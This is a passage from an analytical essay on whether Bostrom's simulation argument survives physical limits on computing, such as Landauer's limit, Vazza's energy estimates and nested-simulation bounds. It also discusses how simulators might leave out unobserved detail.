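A computer must shed all the power it draws as heat. Drexler's logic gives off about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, and Bradbury (1999), in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, quotes Drexler's remark that this "exceeds any possible means of cooling". Small cubes are manageable if coolant runs through them fast enough. But in another message from that year, Bradbury (1999) estimated that a planet-sized machine would spend more than 99.999% of its power on pumping coolant, which is why he preferred thin shells.

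Physics also sets a minimum for the heat that ordinary computing produces, called the Landauer limit. Freitas explains it with a memory register in which a ball sits on one side of a barrier for 0 and on the other for 1. To erase the bit, the machine lowers the barrier, lets the ball move freely, and pushes it back to the 0 side with a spring. Two possible states have become one, and the push turns at least kT ln 2 of work into heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

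Bostrom does not apply this limit to his planetary computer. If each operation erases one bit at 300 K, 10^42 operations per second give off about 3 × 10^21 watts, which is about 17,000 times the sunlight reaching Earth but less than a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output. To radiate that heat at 300 K, the machine would need a surface about as large as the Sun's. An Earth-sized machine would have to be hotter than 3,000 K, and because the limit rises with temperature, it would then give off even more heat. So a compact planetary computer could not reach this speed with irreversible logic, even with perfect components.

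Simulating one history takes relatively little energy by comparison. The top estimate of 1.5 × 10^37 operations would take about 4 × 10^16 joules, equal to a quarter of a second of the sunlight reaching Earth, or three to four hours of the world's present electricity generation.

Real operations erase far more than one bit. Drexler's benchmark processor uses 60 billionths of a watt to perform a billion operations per second. That is 6 × 10^-17 joules per operation, about 20,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit. Resetting all 10,000 of its registers once per cycle would account for roughly half of that energy. At the rounded efficiency used in the table, simulating human history would take about 2.5 hours of the sunlight reaching Earth, compared with a quarter of a second at the minimum.

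Better designs could recover some of this. The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, and a reversible computer avoids erasure by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Drexler's gates are nearly reversible, and each gives off less than a hundredth of the Landauer minimum per cycle. Freitas reports Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible operation could cut the energy per instruction by another factor of at least a hundred. Merkle (1989) also pointed to a proposed superconducting device that would use only 10^-24 joules per operation at 4 K. Even a perfect refrigerator would use about 74 times as much energy to pump that heat up to room temperature, but the total would still be about forty times below the Landauer limit at room temperature. Bradbury cautions that reversible computing needs either extra circuits or extra time to undo calculations, though the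 extra time may not matter much to simulators with a star's energy and no deadline.

### Can simulated people trust their own physics?

All these calculations use the physics of the world we observe. If that world is a simulation, its physical constants and starlight may not be evidence about the computer running it, so the argument seems to undermine the evidence it started from. Bostrom credits an early version of this objection to a 2004 manuscript by F. Besnard. The philosopher Jonathan Birch also raised it in 2013, accusing the argument of selective scepticism because it relies on what we have learned about computing power while casting doubt on whether we know our place in the world.

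Bostrom replies that at least one of the three propositions holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are not in one, the evidence about computing is what it appears to be, and the original reasoning applies. If we are in one, the underlying reality permits simulations, and proposition 3, that almost all people like us are simulated, is true.

The second half of this argument skips a step. If we are in a simulation, then at least one exists, but it doesn't follow that nearly everybody is in one. We might inhabit the only simulation ever made, in a universe with trillions of unsimulated people. Bostrom could answer that this would be a strange coincidence, since most simulated people presumably live where simulations are common, but that would make his conclusion only probable.

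Thomas accepts more of the objection. Whether simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones depends partly on the basement level, the unsimulated reality containing the computer that runs everything else, and simulated people would have little evidence about that level. So he asks what ratio of simulated to unsimulated people we should expect if we assume that we are not simulated. Under that assumption, our physics is the real physics, so estimates of computing power are legitimate evidence. He proves that the odds of our being simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio, provided that we have no other evidence that matters much.

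In his example, if we are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is therefore 10. Being unsimulated gets a weight of 9 in the world without simulations and 1 in the world with them. Being simulated gets 100 times the latter weight, or 100. The odds are therefore 100 to 10 in favour of being simulated, even though the world with simulations looked unlikely at the start.

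One machine of the kind Bostrom describes, running at 10^42 operations per second, would simulate about two trillion human histories in a year, even at the top estimate of the computing a brain requires. A one-in-a-billion chance of that happening would raise the expected ratio of simulated to real histories to about 2,000. Ordinary pessimism about the future therefore does little to block Thomas's argument, but the argument then depends on tiny probabilities of enormous numbers, which nobody is good at estimating.

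Thomas can get high odds that we are simulated, while Kipping found that even odds on simulations being possible keep the probability below 50%, because Thomas's starting probabilities assume that we are unsimulated and Kipping's do not. Suppose a world with no simulations and a world with 100 simulated people for each unsimulated person are equally likely. If they are equally likely assuming we are unsimulated, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 50, and so are the odds that we are simulated. If they are equally likely before that assumption, as in Kipping's calculation, learning that we were unsimulated would reduce the probability of the crowded world to about 1%, so the expected ratio would be about 1. Estimates of computing power suit Thomas's starting point, because they describe what unsimulated people could build. Doubts about whether a program can be conscious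 seem to suit Kipping's, since the arguments about neurons and chips are the same at every level of reality.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, prefers versions of the simulation argument that make no empirical assumptions about advanced civilizations, including about their computing power. He argues that we should be highly confident that either simulated beings of certain types do not greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, or we are simulated ourselves. A shortage of computers is then one possible reason for the first alternative to be true, one of what Chalmers calls sim blockers. Even a large mistake in Bostrom's footnote could change which alternative we should believe, but it could not make both false.

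## How much of the world can simulators leave out?

The figures so far cover only brains, but simulated people also need a world to live in. A civilization with a star's power has some margin for the extra computing this requires. If the environment took a million times as much computing as the brains, one machine running at 10^42 operations per second could still simulate about two million human histories a year, even at the top of Bostrom's range for the brain. But simulating every atom would take far more computing than that, so the environment premise depends on leaving most of the world out.

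### Filling in details on demand

Bostrom argues that simulators need to compute only enough to keep the simulated people from noticing anything wrong. They could omit the fine structure of the Earth's interior. They could store stars and galaxies in highly compressed form, because people observe only a few of their properties from Earth or from spacecraft. Everyday objects in inhabited places might need continuous simulation, but the program could generate microscopic details only when somebody looks through an electron microscope. The viewer usually has no way to check whether those details are consistent with the parts of the microscopic world that nobody is observing.

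Simulators would also have access to the brains they are running. Bostrom suggests that they could track everyone's beliefs, so they would know when someone is about to make a delicate observation and could prepare for it. If something went wrong, they could edit the memories of whoever noticed, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation to avoid the error. In *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Bostrom guesses that monitoring people would take little computation compared with running the simulation. Some errors would be harder to repair. For example, two laboratories might compare old measurements and find a conflict years after the program generated the data. Simulators would then have to edit notebooks and data files as well as memories, or rerun years of history.

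In his FAQ, Bostrom compares leaving out unobserved detail to video games, which draw only what the player can see and create new terrain as the player explores. He expects superintelligent AI to perfect such techniques. He also points out that our brains produce convincing worlds every night in dreams. The dream comparison is weak, because a dream has to convince only one sleeping person who can't properly check it, while simulated physicists would check one another's results for centuries.

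### Shadow-people

Simulators could reduce computation by simplifying people as well as their surroundings. They might skip parts of someone's life and supply false memories of them. They might also simulate only one person or a small group in full, and make everyone else shadow-people, simulated just well enough that the conscious people notice nothing. Bostrom says it is unclear how much computation this would save, or whether people without experiences could behave so convincingly. In the FAQ, he suggests that a program might simulate shadow-people only when they meet a fully simulated person, or fill them in from stored statistical patterns. If simulators preferred to simulate famous people in full, the famous would have an extra reason to suspect that they are simulated.

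An ancestor-simulation contains about 100 billion people, so single-person simulations would have to be about 100 billion times as numerous to hold most simulated people. Needing less computing power would not be enough to make them that numerous. Even if shadow-people and scenery took no computing power, the computing power for one ancestor-simulation could run only about 100 billion single-person simulations, which would hold the same number of conscious people in total. Each single-person simulation would also need its own shadow-people, whereas the conscious people in a full simulation keep one another company, so full simulations would probably hold more conscious people for the same computing power.

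### The work behind the senses

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, object that Bostrom's figure for the senses, 10^8 bits per second, measures the amount of sensory data, not the computation needed to produce it. They point out that chess is not easy to solve even though there are only three possible outcomes (a win for white, a win for black or a draw). The bits that reach one person must be consistent with what everybody else observes and with the laws of physics, which some of those people are testing.

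At 10^8 bits per second, everything that 100 billion people see, hear and feel in their lives comes to about 1.5 × 10^28 bits. The mechanical memory described earlier could hold this in 1,500 cubic metres. Simulators could easily store a consistent history of human experience, but they would first have to produce it.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard represent this unknown by C_Env, the computing needed for a person's environment divided by the computing needed for the person's mind. They don't estimate its value, but they agree with Bostrom that simulators would do best to vary the level of detail and simplify things when nobody is paying close attention. They add that such a simulation could explain why we see no sign of aliens, since the simplified physics far from Earth might not allow life to arise.

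### Vazza's calculation

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) calculates how much energy it would take to simulate the physics itself. He starts from the fact that a region of space of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits of information, where c is the speed of light and ħ is the same constant as in Lloyd's limit. He then multiplies the number of bits by the Landauer limit at 2.7 K, the temperature of the faint microwave radiation that fills space. He applies this method to three cases.

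| Simulation | Finest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Energy to encode it once (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, full resolution | 1.6 × 10^-35 | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 |
| Earth, full resolution | 1.6 × 10^-35 | 9.8 × 10^74 | 3.0 × 10^52 |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10^-23 | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 |

Encoding the universe would take about 3 × 10^30 times the energy in the visible universe. Encoding the Earth at full resolution would require converting a mass comparable to a star cluster into energy, and every time step would require roughly the same amount again. The low-resolution Earth needs only the energy the Sun gives off in two minutes, so Vazza's objection to that case is about speed rather than energy.

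Vazza uses neutrinos to set the low resolution. These particles interact so weakly with matter that many pass straight through the Earth, and IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, records some that have done so. Vazza puts the highest neutrino energy observed in any experiment at about 10^17 electronvolts. A neutrino with that energy has a wavelength of 1.2 × 10^-23 metres, about a hundred-millionth of the width of a proton. He infers that a simulation must resolve the whole planet at this scale, including the interior that Bostrom would leave out.

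The simulation must also advance in steps of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds to follow the neutrino. Vazza imagines running it on a black hole, which he takes to be the fastest computer that physics allows. One simulated second would still take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (He gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but the 4.2 × 10^13 seconds he calculates is about 1.3 million years.) If the program could use coarser steps of 10^-20 seconds, a simulated second would take up to about three hours.

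Even at one operation per bit per step, simulating the low-resolution Earth takes about 4 × 10^82 operations per simulated second. Simulating the brains of 8 billion people takes at most 8 × 10^26. On Vazza's assumptions, the environment therefore requires about 5 × 10^55 times as many operations as the brains, a difference far larger than any margin in the hardware estimates.

Bostrom replies that critiques like Vazza's miss the point, because a simulation does not have to be comprehensive. He adds that simulators could run a far larger number of simulations with the same resources if they simplified them, so a simulated person would probably be in a simplified one. In a commentary with the same title as Vazza's paper, Edge and Brown (2026) also argue that Vazza has refuted something Bostrom never proposed. They explain in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a post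 based on the commentary, that an electron has to behave properly only when somebody measures it. They also cite research suggesting that human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits per second. The chess objection could be raised here too, and they concede that those ten bits might take a lot of computation.

Vazza anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that physics puts no obvious limit on simulating a single person's brain, with everything else a detailed hallucination. But he argues that people who share a world need a consistent model of it, and that once they do experiments, the model quickly grows to cover the whole Earth at very small scales.

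The disputed step is this move from shared experiments to fine-grained physics everywhere, and Edge and Brown are right that Vazza asserts it without much argument. Experiments in a shared world have to agree with one another, but a program might produce results that agree without computing every event in the Earth's core. Physicists already use the planet's density and the probability of a collision to predict how many neutrinos should get through it, and a simulator could decide what IceCube records in the same way. Vazza himself allows in a footnote that simulators could keep astronomers busy with fake data using a modest amount of computing. If they could do this for telescopes, they could probably do it for a neutrino detector too.

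Vazza's figure is therefore an estimate of the resources one very wasteful method would need. Neither side has estimated what resources a consistent fake would need, and Bostrom's confidence that it would need few is mostly a judgement about how clever the simulators would be.

### Computers are the hardest thing to fake

Bostrom makes an exception for devices that use unobserved microscopic events to produce results that people can check. His main example is the computer. Suppose a simulated computer finds the prime factors of a 300-digit number. Anyone can multiply the factors to check them, so the simulators need the correct answer. Unless they know a faster method, they have to do the same work as the simulated machine.

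Bostrom therefore expects that simulators may have to simulate computers continuously, down to individual logic elements, the small circuits that combine bits. He sees no problem in this, because our computing power is negligible by posthuman standards. But he notes that as we build more and faster computers, simulating them might eventually take more computing power than simulating our brains.

By his figures, 8 billion brains need between 8 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^26 operations per second. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that more than 60 of the largest data centres, including some under construction, have the capacity of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 27% of the world's AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 44 million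 would perform about 4.4 × 10^22. An earlier Epoch AI total, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), was just over 15 million, so 44 million may be too high, but either total falls well short of even the lower requirement.

The world's AI chips thus perform between 1/18,000 and 1/18 as many operations as Bostrom estimates for the world's brains. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, the chips would reach Bostrom's lower estimate in about three years and his upper estimate in about ten.

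This comparison counts arithmetic operations, each of which involves many logic elements. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at nearly 2 billion cycles per second. If we count four transistors as one logic element, a program that updated every element of 44 million such chips on every cycle would need about 1.6 × 10^27 operations per second, twice the upper figure for brains. With growth of 2.6 times a year, simulating the chips this way would have taken more operations in total within about six years than simulating every human brain in history.

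Simulators could avoid most of this computation by running the programs directly instead of simulating the circuits, and by faking output that nobody will check. Quantum computers would be harder to simulate if the simulators had only ordinary computers, which seem to need exponentially more steps to simulate many quantum systems. Bostrom answers that simulators could use quantum computers too.

### Simulations inside simulations

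Simulated people would use the most computing power if they ran ancestor-simulations of their own. Bostrom compares this to a virtual machine, a computer simulated on another computer, and notes that such machines can be stacked to any depth. But the computer at the basement level has to do the computing for the whole stack. As simulated people compute more, their simulation runs more slowly unless the simulators give it more power. The people inside can't detect the slowdown, because their brains and clocks slow down together.

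Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard show that, on certain assumptions, nesting leaves most people unsimulated. Besides C_Env, they use four quantities:

- f_Civ is the fraction of people, over a civilization's whole history, who have access to extremely powerful computers.
- f_Ded is the share of that computing power that goes into simulating conscious people.
- R_Cal is the number of brains that each person with access could simulate.
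- f_Eff is the efficiency of the simulation, or one divided by the number of physical operations needed for each simulated operation.

The product f_Civ f_Ded R_Cal is the computing power that a civilization devotes to simulations per member of its population, measured in brains. Multiplying by f_Eff allows for inefficiency, and dividing by 1 + C_Env allows for the cost of each person's environment. The result is the number of people at one level for each person at the level that simulates them:

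f_Pop = f_Civ f_Ded R_Cal f_Eff / (1 + C_Env)

If simulated people run simulations on the same scale as their simulators, their environment includes the computers they use, so C_Env must be at least f_Civ f_Ded R_Cal. Substituting this into the formula gives f_Pop < f_Eff. The total population, as a multiple of the basement's, is at most 1 + f_Pop + f_Pop² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − f_Pop). The fraction of people who are real, meaning unsimulated, is therefore at least 1 − f_Pop, which is greater than 1 − f_Eff. If each simulated operation takes ten physical operations, f_Eff is 0.1, and more than 90% of people are real.

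The enormous size of R_Cal doesn't affect this result. Better computers let a civilization simulate more people, but if those people get equally good computers, simulating each of them takes correspondingly more computation.

The bound is weaker if simulation is efficient. Basement simulators might intercept simulated people's computations and perform them directly, which would raise the average f_Eff. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard reply that the average would still be below 1, but at 0.9 the bound guarantees only that more than 10% of people are real. Their better reply is that if simulated civilizations use all their computing power and devote no more than half of it to simulations, then f_Pop is less than one half at any efficiency, so most people are real.

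Bostrom's solution is that simulators could prevent simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, or end those that do soon after they start. Most civilizations would then be what he calls "leaf nodes" of the simulation tree, simulated but never running genuine simulations of their own.

If simulators stop civilizations early, we can no longer assume that C_Env is at least f_Civ f_Ded R_Cal. C_Env describes the environment of the simulated people, while R_Cal describes the computing power of their simulators, and the two are linked only if both levels compute on a similar scale. In a civilization stopped early, C_Env covers only scenery and comparatively primitive computers, so the simulators' huge R_Cal no longer cancels out.

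Suppose that real people devote enough computing power to simulate 10^12 brains for each member of their population, and that f_Eff is 0.1. If simulated people do the same, there is less than one person at the first simulated level for every ten real people. If simulators stop every simulated civilization before it does this, and simulating the environment takes as much computing power as simulating the brains, there are 50 billion for every real person. Even if one simulated person in a thousand belongs to a civilization that goes on to compute on the same scale as the real one, people at the first simulated level still outnumber real people by about 100 to one.

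Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that if we are simulated, this policy would give us reason to expect the simulators to stop us too. He now adds that they could end a civilization without ending the people in it. Early termination also weakens his claim that if we ever ran ancestor-simulations, we would have to conclude that we are simulated ourselves. In the last example, the civilizations that run full-scale simulations contain about nine real people for every simulated one. A civilization that reached that stage without interference would have good reason to think it was at the basement level, unless the basement's computers were far more powerful than its own.

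Carroll (2016), in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*, raises a different problem about nesting. Each level has less computing power than the one that simulates it, so simulations become coarser until the people at the lowest level cannot run any. Most people would live at that level, which conflicts with the argument's starting assumption that people like us could create simulations easily. One possible reply is that some simulations are stopped early. The people in a stopped civilization are at a lowest level, but its physics may well permit simulations that they never get to run. When Carroll asked on the podcast why most people wouldn't be in the crudest simulations, which need the least computing power, Bostrom answered that simulators also consider the benefits, and that their most common purposes might require more than the minimum of detail.
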